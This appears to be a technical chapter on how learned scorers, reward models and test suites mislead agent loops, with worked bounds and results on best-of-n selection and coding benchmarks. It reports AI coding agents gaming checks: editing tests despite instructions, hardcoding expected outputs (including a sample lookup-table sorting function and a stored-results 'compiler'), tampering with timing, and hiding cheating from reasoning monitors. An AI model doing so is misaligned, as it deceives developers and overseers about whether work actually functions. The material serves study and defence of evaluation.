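The evidence an evaluator reads may matter more than whether the evaluator is a rule or a language model judge. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a long-running agent that reviews its own work but cannot declare a cycle finished. A separate evaluator decides that on its own schedule, reading the database, the version history and the web analytics instead of the agent's transcript. The agent's wording therefore can't influence the decision, unless the agent can edit the records that the evaluator reads.

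## Searching over plans with a learned scorer

The agents in the previous section revised one piece of work at a time. A planner can instead draft many plans at once, have an evaluator score them, and carry out the highest-scoring one. The evaluators in this section are learned scorers, models trained to predict how good a plan or a step is. A planner that uses one tends to pick plans that the scorer overrates, even when it has no critiques to learn from.

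*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots. The study involves no LLM, but it is useful here because the robots replan at every step and the simulator gives the true value of every plan, which developers of LLM agents rarely know.

### A robot that replans at every step

The clearest results come from a robot arm that has to open a drawer or slide a plate. The arm starts with a policy, a program that picks an action for each situation, which Bakshi and Bose trained to imitate ten scripted demonstrations. The policy already succeeds every time. The planner tries to improve on it as follows:

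1. Take the policy's plan for the next 20 steps, make 256 copies and add different random noise to each.
2. Simulate each copy and have the scorer rate it.
3. Average the 256 plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
4. Carry out the first action of the averaged plan, then start again from the new state.

An episode lasts 150 steps, so the scorer rates 38,400 plans before it ends.

The temperature, λ, controls how strongly the planner favours high scores. Each plan's weight is proportional to e^(score/λ). At λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, a plan that scores one point more than another gets 1.4 times the weight. At λ = 0.01, their hard search, the top plan gets practically all the weight. At a very high temperature every plan counts equally, the noise mostly cancels out, and the robot does roughly what the policy would have done anyway.

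The scorer is a small neural network trained on pairs of short clips of the arm, each pair labelled with the better clip. In most experiments a program labelled the pairs, and its labels matched the true ranking on 86% to 88% of them. The two researchers also labelled some pairs themselves without knowing the true ranking. The table shows the true return (the task's actual reward summed over an episode), with the number of successful runs in brackets.

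| | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without search | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Gentle search | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) | 950 (20 of 20) |
| Hard search | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

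The last row shows that the planner works well when its scores are right, so the losses come from the scorer. With human labels, hard search reduced the policy's success rate at opening the drawer from 100% to zero. On the plate task, the return fell by more than half between gentle and hard search, although 15 of the 20 runs still succeeded.

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search overtook gentle search on the drawer, with a return of 948 compared with 899, but on the plate it still cut the return from 977 to 319. Hard search also helped when the arm had to open a window, raising the return from 295 to at least 375 regardless of how many labels the scorer had learned from.

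### Why 88% accuracy was not enough

Developers usually test a scorer on pairs held out of its training. The drawer scorer trained on 500 labels picked the better clip in 88% of such pairs. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns on the planner's own 256 proposals. If both scores and returns are normally distributed, a scorer with that correlation puts about 52% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

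Both figures can be right because they come from different kinds of comparison. The clips came from runs with noise levels ranging from none to high, so many pairs probably showed a good attempt next to a poor one, whereas the proposals all start from the same state and are variations on one plan. Similarly, a judge of leave summaries could always prefer a finished summary to a page of notes, yet rank a dozen finished drafts almost at random. The scorer can also do better on the proposals than on the labelled data. For a simulated hopping robot, its correlation with the true reward was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

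The human labels produced the most accurate scorer, at 97% on held-out pairs, but the worst planning. Bakshi and Bose traced the poor planning to 55 of the 300 pairs, in which the labeller couldn't tell the two options apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result, but when they dropped the 55 close pairs instead, the drawer never opened. The planner depends on the scorer ordering close pairs correctly, and accuracy on easy pairs doesn't measure that.

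A weak scorer does harm because hard search uses a single noisy copy of the policy's plan, whereas averaging all 256 copies cancels most of the noise. Adding noise typically lowered the plan's true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, so the scorer has to find a copy good enough to make up the difference. With a correlation of 0.07 and normally distributed scores, the top-scoring copy is only about 0.2 standard deviations better than an average one. In the window task, noise lowered the return by just 0.33 standard deviations and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0, so search helped.

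Replanning at every step causes two further problems. Each choice can move the robot into states that the labelled clips never covered, where the scorer usually ranked proposals even less accurately. In one recorded episode, the arm lifted its hand into an empty part of the workspace and missed the drawer. A plan may also score well only because of its later actions, which the robot may never take because it replans after the first one.

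Monitoring the score of the episode that the robot actually carried out would reveal only some of these failures. On the drawer with synthetic labels, that score rose sharply as the true return fell, so a developer would have seen apparent progress. On the plate task, and with human labels, the score fell too. Bakshi and Bose's interpretation, which they have not proved, is that the planner found states the scorer overrates in the first case, and in the second kept pursuing plans that didn't hold up after the next replan.

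### How much error a search can tolerate

A short derivation gives a limit on how far a search can mislead. For plan i, let J_i be the true return, S_i the score, and e_i = S_i − J_i the scorer's error. Let w_i be the weight that the planner gives the plan, scaled so that the average weight is 1. Compared with treating all plans equally, the search gains the average of (w_i − 1) × J_i in true return and the average of (w_i − 1) × S_i in score. Subtracting one from the other gives

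scored gain − true gain = average of (w_i − 1) × (e_i − ē),

where ē is the average error. Subtracting ē changes nothing, because the terms w_i − 1 add up to zero. An error that raises every score equally is therefore harmless. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root mean squares, so

|scored gain − true gain| ≤ σ × s.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals, and s is the root mean square of w_i − 1, which measures how far the search has moved from equal weights.

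If the planner picks the single best of 256 plans, that plan has a weight of 256 and the others have 0, so s = √255, or about 16. When scores are normally distributed, the top one of 256 is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The true gain is certain to be positive only if 2.8 times the spread of the scores exceeds 16σ, so the error spread σ must be below about 0.18 of the score spread. The derivation doesn't depend on robots, so it also applies to LLM agents, and the table includes limits for the smaller numbers of candidates they might consider.

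| Candidates | Distance moved, s | Average lead of the top score | Largest error spread that guarantees a gain | Correlation this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The lead and the error spread are measured in standard deviations of the scores. The distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates, while the lead grows much more slowly, so a larger search needs a better scorer. The planner can also search less hard among the same candidates. For example, averaging the best 16 of 256 plans moves only 3.9 units and tolerates an error spread of about 0.5.

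These limits apply to the worst case, in which the scorer overrates the very plan that the search picks. If the errors were independent normal noise, picking the top score would improve the plan on average whenever the correlation was positive. So a scorer that misses the limit offers no guarantee, but it won't necessarily do harm. In tests on single decisions, hard search gained more on average than a cautious rule in ten of thirteen settings. But at its worst state in each setting, it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations, and a planner that decides 150 times per episode has many chances to reach a bad state.

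### Choosing how hard to search

If a developer knows that the error spread is at most σ, the search can guarantee a true gain of

scored gain − σ × s.

Bakshi and Bose prove which weights make this guarantee as large as possible:

w_i = max(0, (S_i − c) / λ), with λ chosen so that λ × s = σ.

Plans that score below the cutoff c get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far they exceed it. The planner sets c so that the average weight is 1. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no weighting guarantees a gain, and the planner should weight all the plans equally.

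The developer still has to estimate σ. Disagreement among several scorers is a poor guide, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. With five of them, it understated the error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose instead take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, rank each pair, and count the share a that the scorer puts in the same order. Assuming normal distributions, they then calculate

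ρ = sin(π × (a − 0.5)) and σ = (spread of the scores) × √(1 − ρ²).

If the scorer agrees on at most 50% of pairs, the planner doesn't search. At 75% agreement, ρ is 0.71 and σ is 0.71 of the score spread. At 90%, σ falls to 0.31 and the planner can search much harder.

A sample of 100 pairs gives only a rough estimate. If the true agreement is 52%, the measured share will usually fall between about 42% and 62%, so the estimate of ρ could be as high as 0.37. Bakshi and Bose found that using a lower confidence bound on the share reduced the losses but also reduced some of the gains.

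With the 100 pairs ranked by true return, the rule scored 840 on the drawer with synthetic labels, 852 with human labels and 959 on the plate. All 150 runs succeeded. The rule did far better than hard search and was the safest remedy tested, but the policy without any search did better still in all three cases. The rule beat the policy on the hopping robot, 539 to 502, but gave up some of the benefit of search in the window task. It mainly limits the damage from search, so a developer whose agent already succeeds should first check whether search is worth using at all.

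A real robot has no access to the true return, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When one author ranked them for a scorer trained on their own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. People can't detect mistakes that the scorer learned from their own labels. Both authors also called about 70% of the pairs ties, and leaving out the ties made the scorer look better than it was. After correcting for this, the drawer opened in all 10 runs with the first author's rankings too.

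Labeling clips from the planner's own episodes helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, let the planner use it, and used the other 250 labels on clips from the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. When they also subtracted the disagreement among five scorers from each score, it reached 975, which beat the original policy and matched the result with 2,000 ordinary labels.

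These results come from simulations with small networks, two human labellers and mostly ten runs per result. The bound holds regardless because it follows from simple algebra, but the losses could be much larger or smaller in other systems.

### Picking the best of n answers

At its hardest setting, the robot's planner generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, as many LLM systems do. This is called best-of-n selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how it goes wrong for language models. The scorers were reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then selected answers with a small model and graded the winners with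 the large one.

As n increased, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The results fitted the curve

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how much selection changes the answers, and α and β depend on the scorer. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data slowed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, scorers of every size were barely better than chance.

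The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, the n at which the gain disappears can be far larger than the best n. If the best n is 16, the gain disappears at about 4,200, so a developer who goes somewhat past the peak loses little. The robot results fitted the same kind of curve, but with 500 labels the curves for the drawer and the plate sloped downward from the start. For the drawer, the initial slope turned positive at about 1,200 labels.

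In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe a method for finding the selection strength at which true quality peaks. They prove that, as selection gets stronger, the average true quality of the selected answer either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to keep rising, so a developer has to measure quality to find out which case applies.

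Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both the scorer's rating and a true rating. It replaces each score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If r(u) is the true quality at percentile u, the average quality of the best of n is

f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

and HedgeTune looks for the n at which f stops rising.

Suppose the true quality of a leave summary is r(u) = u − 0.5 × u^50. Quality then follows the judge's ranking closely for most drafts, peaks at 0.92 near the 94th percentile, and drops to 0.5 at the top, where the judge overrates padded drafts. The integral is then n/(n + 1) − 0.5 × n/(n + 50).

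| Drafts, n | Average quality of the selected draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |

The best choice is 11 drafts. With 1,000, nearly all the benefit is gone, even though the judge is wrong about only a small share of drafts.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer selection method, which picks one of the n answers at random but gives higher-scoring answers better odds. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a scorer that was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned version achieved roughly 10% more true reward than always picking the top-scoring answer.

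HedgeTune's weak point is its reliance on true ratings. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model could supply them. HedgeTune would then find the best n according to those ratings, including any errors in them. As with a calibrated threshold, the developer also has to recalibrate when the agent starts writing different kinds of drafts.

Many systems first discard candidates that fail a safety check and then pick the highest-scoring one that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, point out that the second step can undo the first. Suppose 1% of candidates are unsafe but pass the check and outscore every safe one. The system then picks an unsafe candidate 63% of the time when there are 100 candidates and 99% of the time when there are 500.

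The safety of the selected answers depends heavily on the scorer. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with a safety model, and used two reward models to select from the same filtered answers. As the number of candidates per request rose from 1 to 256, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model and fell to 6.8% with the other. Their theory covers only independent candidates, and they suspect that planners adapting to the scores could amplify the errors more.

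### Scoring each step of an LLM agent

Choosing the best of n finished attempts doesn't suit tasks with lasting effects, such as buying a plane ticket. A process reward model scores each step instead. The agent proposes a few actions, the model scores them, and the software carries out the one with the highest score. The robot's planner works similarly, but it scores 20-step plans instead of single actions and compares far more candidates.

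*WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained such a scorer for agents that use websites. The scorer first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then judges how far each proposed action advances them. It learned from 40,000 comparisons between an expert's action and a worse one. The table shows the percentage of 165 web tasks that agents solved when they chose among five actions at each step. One version used GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, with a prompt and a checklist but no special training.

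| Agent | No scorer | Prompted GPT-4o-mini | Trained scorer, 3 billion parameters | Trained scorer, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.6 | 24.2 | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 26.7 | 37.0 | 39.4 |

With the larger trained scorer, GPT-4o-mini outperformed GPT-4o alone. The prompted scorer did not help GPT-4o-mini and may have hurt GPT-4o, though that difference is only eight tasks. Without the checklist, the prompted scorer lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate to 15.8%. Choosing among five actions is mild selection by the standard of the bound above, but even mild selection doesn't help when the scorer can't tell good actions from bad.

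The trained scorer also served as a replanning trigger. Whenever an action scored lower than the one before it, the agent received the scorer's feedback and revised the action. With this trigger, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.9%, a gain of seven tasks that could be due to chance. The trigger can also flag a necessary step. Kim and colleagues mention a scroll that got a low score although it would have revealed the information the agent needed.

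*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a scorer on ALFWorld, the simulated household chores from earlier sections. The scorer estimates how likely an action is to lead to success, based on how often the agent succeeded after taking that action in earlier runs. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 actions at each step raised a small agent's success rate from 73.9% to 84.3%. For three other versions of the agent, the gain was about three points, or four of 134 tasks.

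Whether a wider search helps depends on what the scorer learned to judge. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao et al., 2025) tested agents that explored several partial runs in parallel on a simulated shopping site. For an agent with half a billion parameters, the search was widened from two partial runs with two new actions each to eight runs with eight actions each. Success fell from 19.5% to 8.0% with a scorer trained to judge final outcomes, but rose from 30.5% to 62.5% with the paper's step scorer. The outcome scorer had learned from complete runs, so it was probably unreliable on unfinished ones. Success with the outcome scorer did not fall sharply for a larger agent or on the two other tasks tested.

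*SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026), the one result here for coding agents, is less encouraging. It trained its scorer with rewards based on rules of thumb, such as opening a relevant file, changing the right one and not repeating actions. On 100 real bugs, the scorer cut the average run from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but the agent fixed 51 bugs instead of 57 and the cost per bug rose from about 3 to 5 cents. The drop of six bugs could easily be due to chance. The deeper problem seems to be that the scorer learned to recognize tidy work, which is a poor guide to whether the bug is fixed. Its scores averaged 0.489 in successful runs and 0.482 in failed ones.

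Mild selection can also add up over a long task. By the formula for d above, choosing the best of five actions at each step adds ln 5 − 4/5, or 0.81, to d². Over 20 steps the total can reach 16.2, as much as picking the best of about 29 million complete runs. The real figure is lower when several of the five actions are the same, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against using this distance to compare different methods. Even so, five candidates per step may be enough to expose a scorer's weaknesses.

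Training an agent against a step scorer puts even more optimization pressure on the scorer. When Choudhury trained an agent against a scorer based on 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate eventually fell from 82% to 70%, while the average score the scorer gave it on validation tasks kept rising. Training several scorers on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose too. Choudhury leaves open how to detect the problem without measuring success directly.

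The robot study suggests a check that takes less work than measuring success after every change. At a sample of steps, a developer could use prefix branching, described earlier, to continue from each of two actions the agent proposed to the end of the task several times, and see whether the scorer prefers the action that succeeds more often.

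## Coding agents that treat passing tests as the goal

A coding agent rarely needs a learned scorer, because the system can run the agent's code. The developer supplies a test suite, a set of small programs that call the new code and compare its output with the expected output. If a test fails, the system adds the error message to the agent's context, and the agent edits the code again. The task ends when every test passes.

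Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the suite checks three lists. This function passes:

```
def sort(numbers):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3],
               (9, 4): [4, 9],
               (5, 5, 0): [0, 5, 5]}
    return answers[tuple(numbers)]
```

A sorting function that only stores the answers to its three tests can't sort any other list. Adding twenty more tests doesn't help if the agent can read them, because it can store those answers too. Testing the function on a single list the agent has never seen would show that it doesn't sort.

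Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe such evaluators as lossy compression, because a real sorting algorithm and a table of stored answers get the same score. The score therefore can't steer an agent towards the real algorithm.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

You usually can't tell from a pass whether the agent cheated. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests of two existing benchmarks in two ways. The one-off version changes one expected value, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so the suite requires both 4 and 5.

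The agents' instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent's cheating rate is the share of these tasks it passes, and the ideal rate is zero.

Zhong and colleagues made 349 tasks of each kind from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs described earlier, and 103 of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test suite that the original fix or an empty edit could pass. Agents could read and edit the test files and received feedback after each failed submission.

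GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on real bugs, but only 2.9% of those based on puzzles. On the conflicting tasks based on real bugs, it passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% and o3 passed 49%. All eight models averaged 38%.

I think the conflicting tasks give the less ambiguous figure, because no honest reading of the task can satisfy tests that require two different results from the same call. When a description doesn't match a single test, an agent might honestly conclude that the description is out of date.

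The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests despite the instruction not to. Some wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result. Others wrote code that tracked how many times a function had been called, so that it could return 4 the first time and 5 the second. In one run, GPT-5 created a type of value that was treated as equal to any text, so contradictory comparisons both succeeded. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs on the conflicting bug tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly.

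Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original bug was to fix, the more often agents cheated on its impossible version. They suggest that an agent may have to understand the code before it can find a shortcut.

All eight models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe current agents. The rates also apply only to tasks with a wrong test, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

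### Instructions, access and a way out

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often the models cheated on the puzzles. With the two loosest of four prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks whose tests conflicted with the description. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The loosest prompt asked agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so a pass shows only which of two incompatible instructions the agent dropped. But the second-loosest prompt didn't mention passing the tests, and both models still cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. The choice of prompt made no significant difference on the unaltered puzzles, so the strict wording seems to have little downside.

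It helped less with real bugs. The table shows cheating rates on the conflicting version of those tasks.

| | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Strict instructions and an option to quit | 9% | 12% | much smaller drop |

With the option to quit, agents could submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run at once. The strict instructions already told agents to stop if they found a wrong test, but in the main experiment they had to complete a fixed number of turns and kept receiving messages that their code had failed. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 may therefore come from a loop in which only a pass counted as finishing. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with broken tools, agents also stopped more often when the prompt explained when to stop.

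Repeated feedback makes cheating somewhat more common. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate on ordinary bugs from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Some of the gain in the pass rate may also come from cheating. Zhong and colleagues inspected some of the ordinary runs that an LLM monitor had flagged, and most involved edited tests or code written for a particular test.

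They also restricted access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but lowered success on ordinary bugs, since agents could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only preserved that success and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but it didn't stop an agent from writing code that recognises a test. Locking the files protects the evaluator from being edited, but it doesn't prevent the stored answers in the sorting example, which exploit what the evaluator fails to check.

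### Visible and held-out tests

Held-out tests are tests that the agent never sees. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used them to check more recent agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test joins two tables and groups the result. The description requires such combinations, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues measure

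gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source tool with several other models. Nearly all scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under each of three search strategies. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores, but none had a gap of zero.

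Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The trend is loose, with an R² of 0.21, but the worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

The most blatant case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Like the sorting function above, its "compiler" looked up each test and printed the stored result.

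| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored results | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Database with separately written features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

The agent had already written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. The search strategy kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it replaced a program that partly worked with one that didn't work at all. This is the selection problem from the previous section, except that the scorer made no random errors and measured exactly what the tests covered.

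Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. More often, as with the database, the agent wrote each feature in isolation, and the features couldn't exchange the information that a combined query needs.

I don't think this kind of gap is always reward hacking, although Zhao and colleagues define it that way. Suppose an honest agent gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently, and each visible test checks one feature while each held-out test combines four. The program passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14 points with no gaming. If the agent gets each feature right 90% of the time, the gap is 24 points. Features can conflict in more ways in larger programs, so honest mistakes could also explain part of the trend with code size.

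*Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones is not, on its own, evidence of reward hacking. In its experiments on programming problems, a monitor looks for code that copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that can't generalise. The paper then reports the share of solutions flagged as cheating among those that passed the visible tests. A developer who wants to know whether the program works needs only the hidden-test score. Whether the agent cheated matters for choosing a remedy, because an agent that can't make the features work together needs help with the design, which stricter rules against cheating won't provide.

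To narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues let the agent see tests of combined features too, with mixed results. On the database task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, presumably because the agent now got feedback on a problem it could fix. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

More rounds of editing didn't reliably close the gap either. In several settings, the worst gaps widened during the search, as one would expect if agents respond to each failed visible test with a narrow fix.

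### Three values for one time horizon

Cheating can also leave evaluators unable to say how capable a model is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how they treat runs in which the model cheated.

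| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest and lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. According to R&D World, METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated.

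METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible but can err in both directions. If the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating, 11.3 hours is too low. But undetected cheating counts as success under all three treatments, which pushes the estimates up.

A loop that stops when the tests pass records a cheating run as a success. This is the most generous way to treat such a run, and it follows from using the pass as the stopping signal, even if nobody chose it.

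Agents can also tamper with the evaluation itself. In a 2025 report that Zhong and colleagues cite, METR described how models such as o3 altered the timing function to trick the scoring software.

### A perfect score for returning everything

Sometimes the flaw is in the formula for the score. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes CodeProbe, a tool that scores agents on tasks drawn from Jarmak's own code repositories. For one day, its scorer included a reward based on recall, the share of the relevant material that the agent returned. An agent could have earned a perfect 1.0 by returning the whole repository. Jarmak noticed the flaw, withdrew the reward the next day, and made F1 the default. F1 also takes account of precision, the share of the returned material that is relevant:

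F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision).

Suppose a repository has 1,000 files, of which 10 are relevant to a bug.

| Agent's answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 files | 100% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 12 files, 8 of them relevant | 80% | 67% | 0.73 |

Recall ranks the useless answer first, and F1 reverses the order. Adding a file never lowers recall, however unlikely the file is to be relevant, but it raises expected F1 only if the file's chance of being relevant exceeds half the current F1, which is about 36% for the agent with 12 files.

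Jarmak mentions that agents could still game F1 by shaping what they return to suit the scorer. No agent is reported to have exploited the recall reward. Its flaw was easy to find because the best strategy under the metric was absurd. A developer can look for similar flaws in advance by scoring a few absurd answers, such as returning everything, returning nothing, and giving the same answer to every task.

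### How much do several checks help?

If every check has gaps, a developer might require an agent's work to pass several. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, derives a limit on how much gaming can then get through. Let s_k be the probability that check k catches a false claim of success. If the checks err independently, then

gaming rate ≤ (1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × … × (1 − s_K).

If three checks each catch 70% of false claims and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.3³, or 2.7%, of those claims. But if all three miss the same claims, the second and third checks add nothing, and 30% still get through.

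Real checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all three checks miss the same one in ten false claims and err independently on the rest. To catch 70% overall, each must catch 78% of the remaining claims. Together they miss 11%, four times what they would miss if all their errors were independent, and adding more checks with the same blind spot can't reduce that below 10%. Three test suites that one model wrote from one description could easily share a blind spot like this. The panels of LLM judges in earlier sections did, since when one judge accepted a wrong answer, the others often did too.

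The 70% assumption is generous. In *ImpossibleBench*, LLM monitors that read the full record of a run caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on real bugs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified satisfying a false test as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the excuse.

A second problem arises in a loop that retries until the work passes. The product limits the share of all claims that are false and go undetected, but a developer usually cares about the share of accepted work that is false. The table shows this share, assuming that every honest attempt is correct and passes.

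| Attempts that game the checks | Accepted work that is gamed, independent checks | Accepted work that is gamed, identical misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 73% |

When an agent almost always games the checks, a fifth of the accepted work is false even with three independent checks. Retries select for whatever the checks miss, as in the first section's calculation.

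Each added check can also reject good work. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of correct programs, they reject 14% between them.

Su's experiments provide little evidence about the bound. In a simulation, replacing a review based on several measures with one based on success alone raised the gaming rate only from 11.5% to 11.7%. In 240 runs with two real models, the gaming rate was at most 1.7% in any setting. The tasks offered few opportunities for gaming because they were short and had answers that a program could check. The bound also treats each check's catch rate as fixed, although an agent that learns what a check detects can lower that rate.

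Jarmak argues that what matters is who controls each check. Averaging the test results, a style score and a judge's rating gives the agent one new number to optimise, and gains on one part can hide a loss on another. It is safer to let a serious failure on any one check block the work, as in the fixed gates that can overrule a judge. It is also safer to keep at least one check that the agent can't influence.

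### Evaluators the agent can't edit or read

Preventing edits is the easier of the two. In Jarmak's system for reviewing agents' code, the reviewer reads its rules from the main version of the project, not from the proposed change, so an agent can't loosen a rule in the same change that breaks it. If the rules are missing, the check fails, because an empty list of rules would approve everything. Similarly, in the read-only condition of *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues restored any edited tests before scoring.

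This also guards against some of the constraint-breaking that can follow an error message, since an agent that can't reach the evaluator can't edit it to remove the error. The agent can still change other things that nobody protected.

Agents were less successful when the tests were hidden, so a reasonable compromise is to use two suites. The agent uses a visible suite to decide when to edit again. The developer runs a held-out suite only after the agent has finished, and uses it to decide whether to accept the result.

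If a held-out test fails and the system shows the agent the input and expected output, the agent can store that answer in a lookup table, and the test is no longer held out. Reporting only pass or fail for the whole suite reveals at most one bit per attempt, so a few attempts can't give away the answers. But if the agent keeps trying until the suite passes, the loop selects for programs that happen to satisfy that suite. It is better to send a failure to a person, or to allow one or two fresh attempts and then replace the tests.

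*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four small models with rewards from an evaluator that they can exploit. A stricter evaluator scores the same programs but never contributes to the reward, so its results remain usable for auditing. If the pass rate rises only on the first evaluator, the models are learning to exploit it.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning need similar protection. Jarmak discusses a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which these monitors detected cheating much better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions. When the researchers trained models hard against the monitor, the models kept cheating but their reasoning looked innocent. Jarmak points out that a developer can cause the same problem without training by rerunning an agent until the monitor raises no alarm, which amounts to choosing the run that best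 evades the monitor. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation or a human review, not just another attempt.

LLM judges may be better than held-out tests at distinguishing cheating from broken code. Zhao and colleagues cite *EvilGenie*, a benchmark in which LLM judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. A judge can find a table of stored answers in the code, whereas a failed test shows only that something is wrong. Judges and tests also tend to fail for different reasons, so a judge is a better candidate for an independent check than a second test suite written from the same description.
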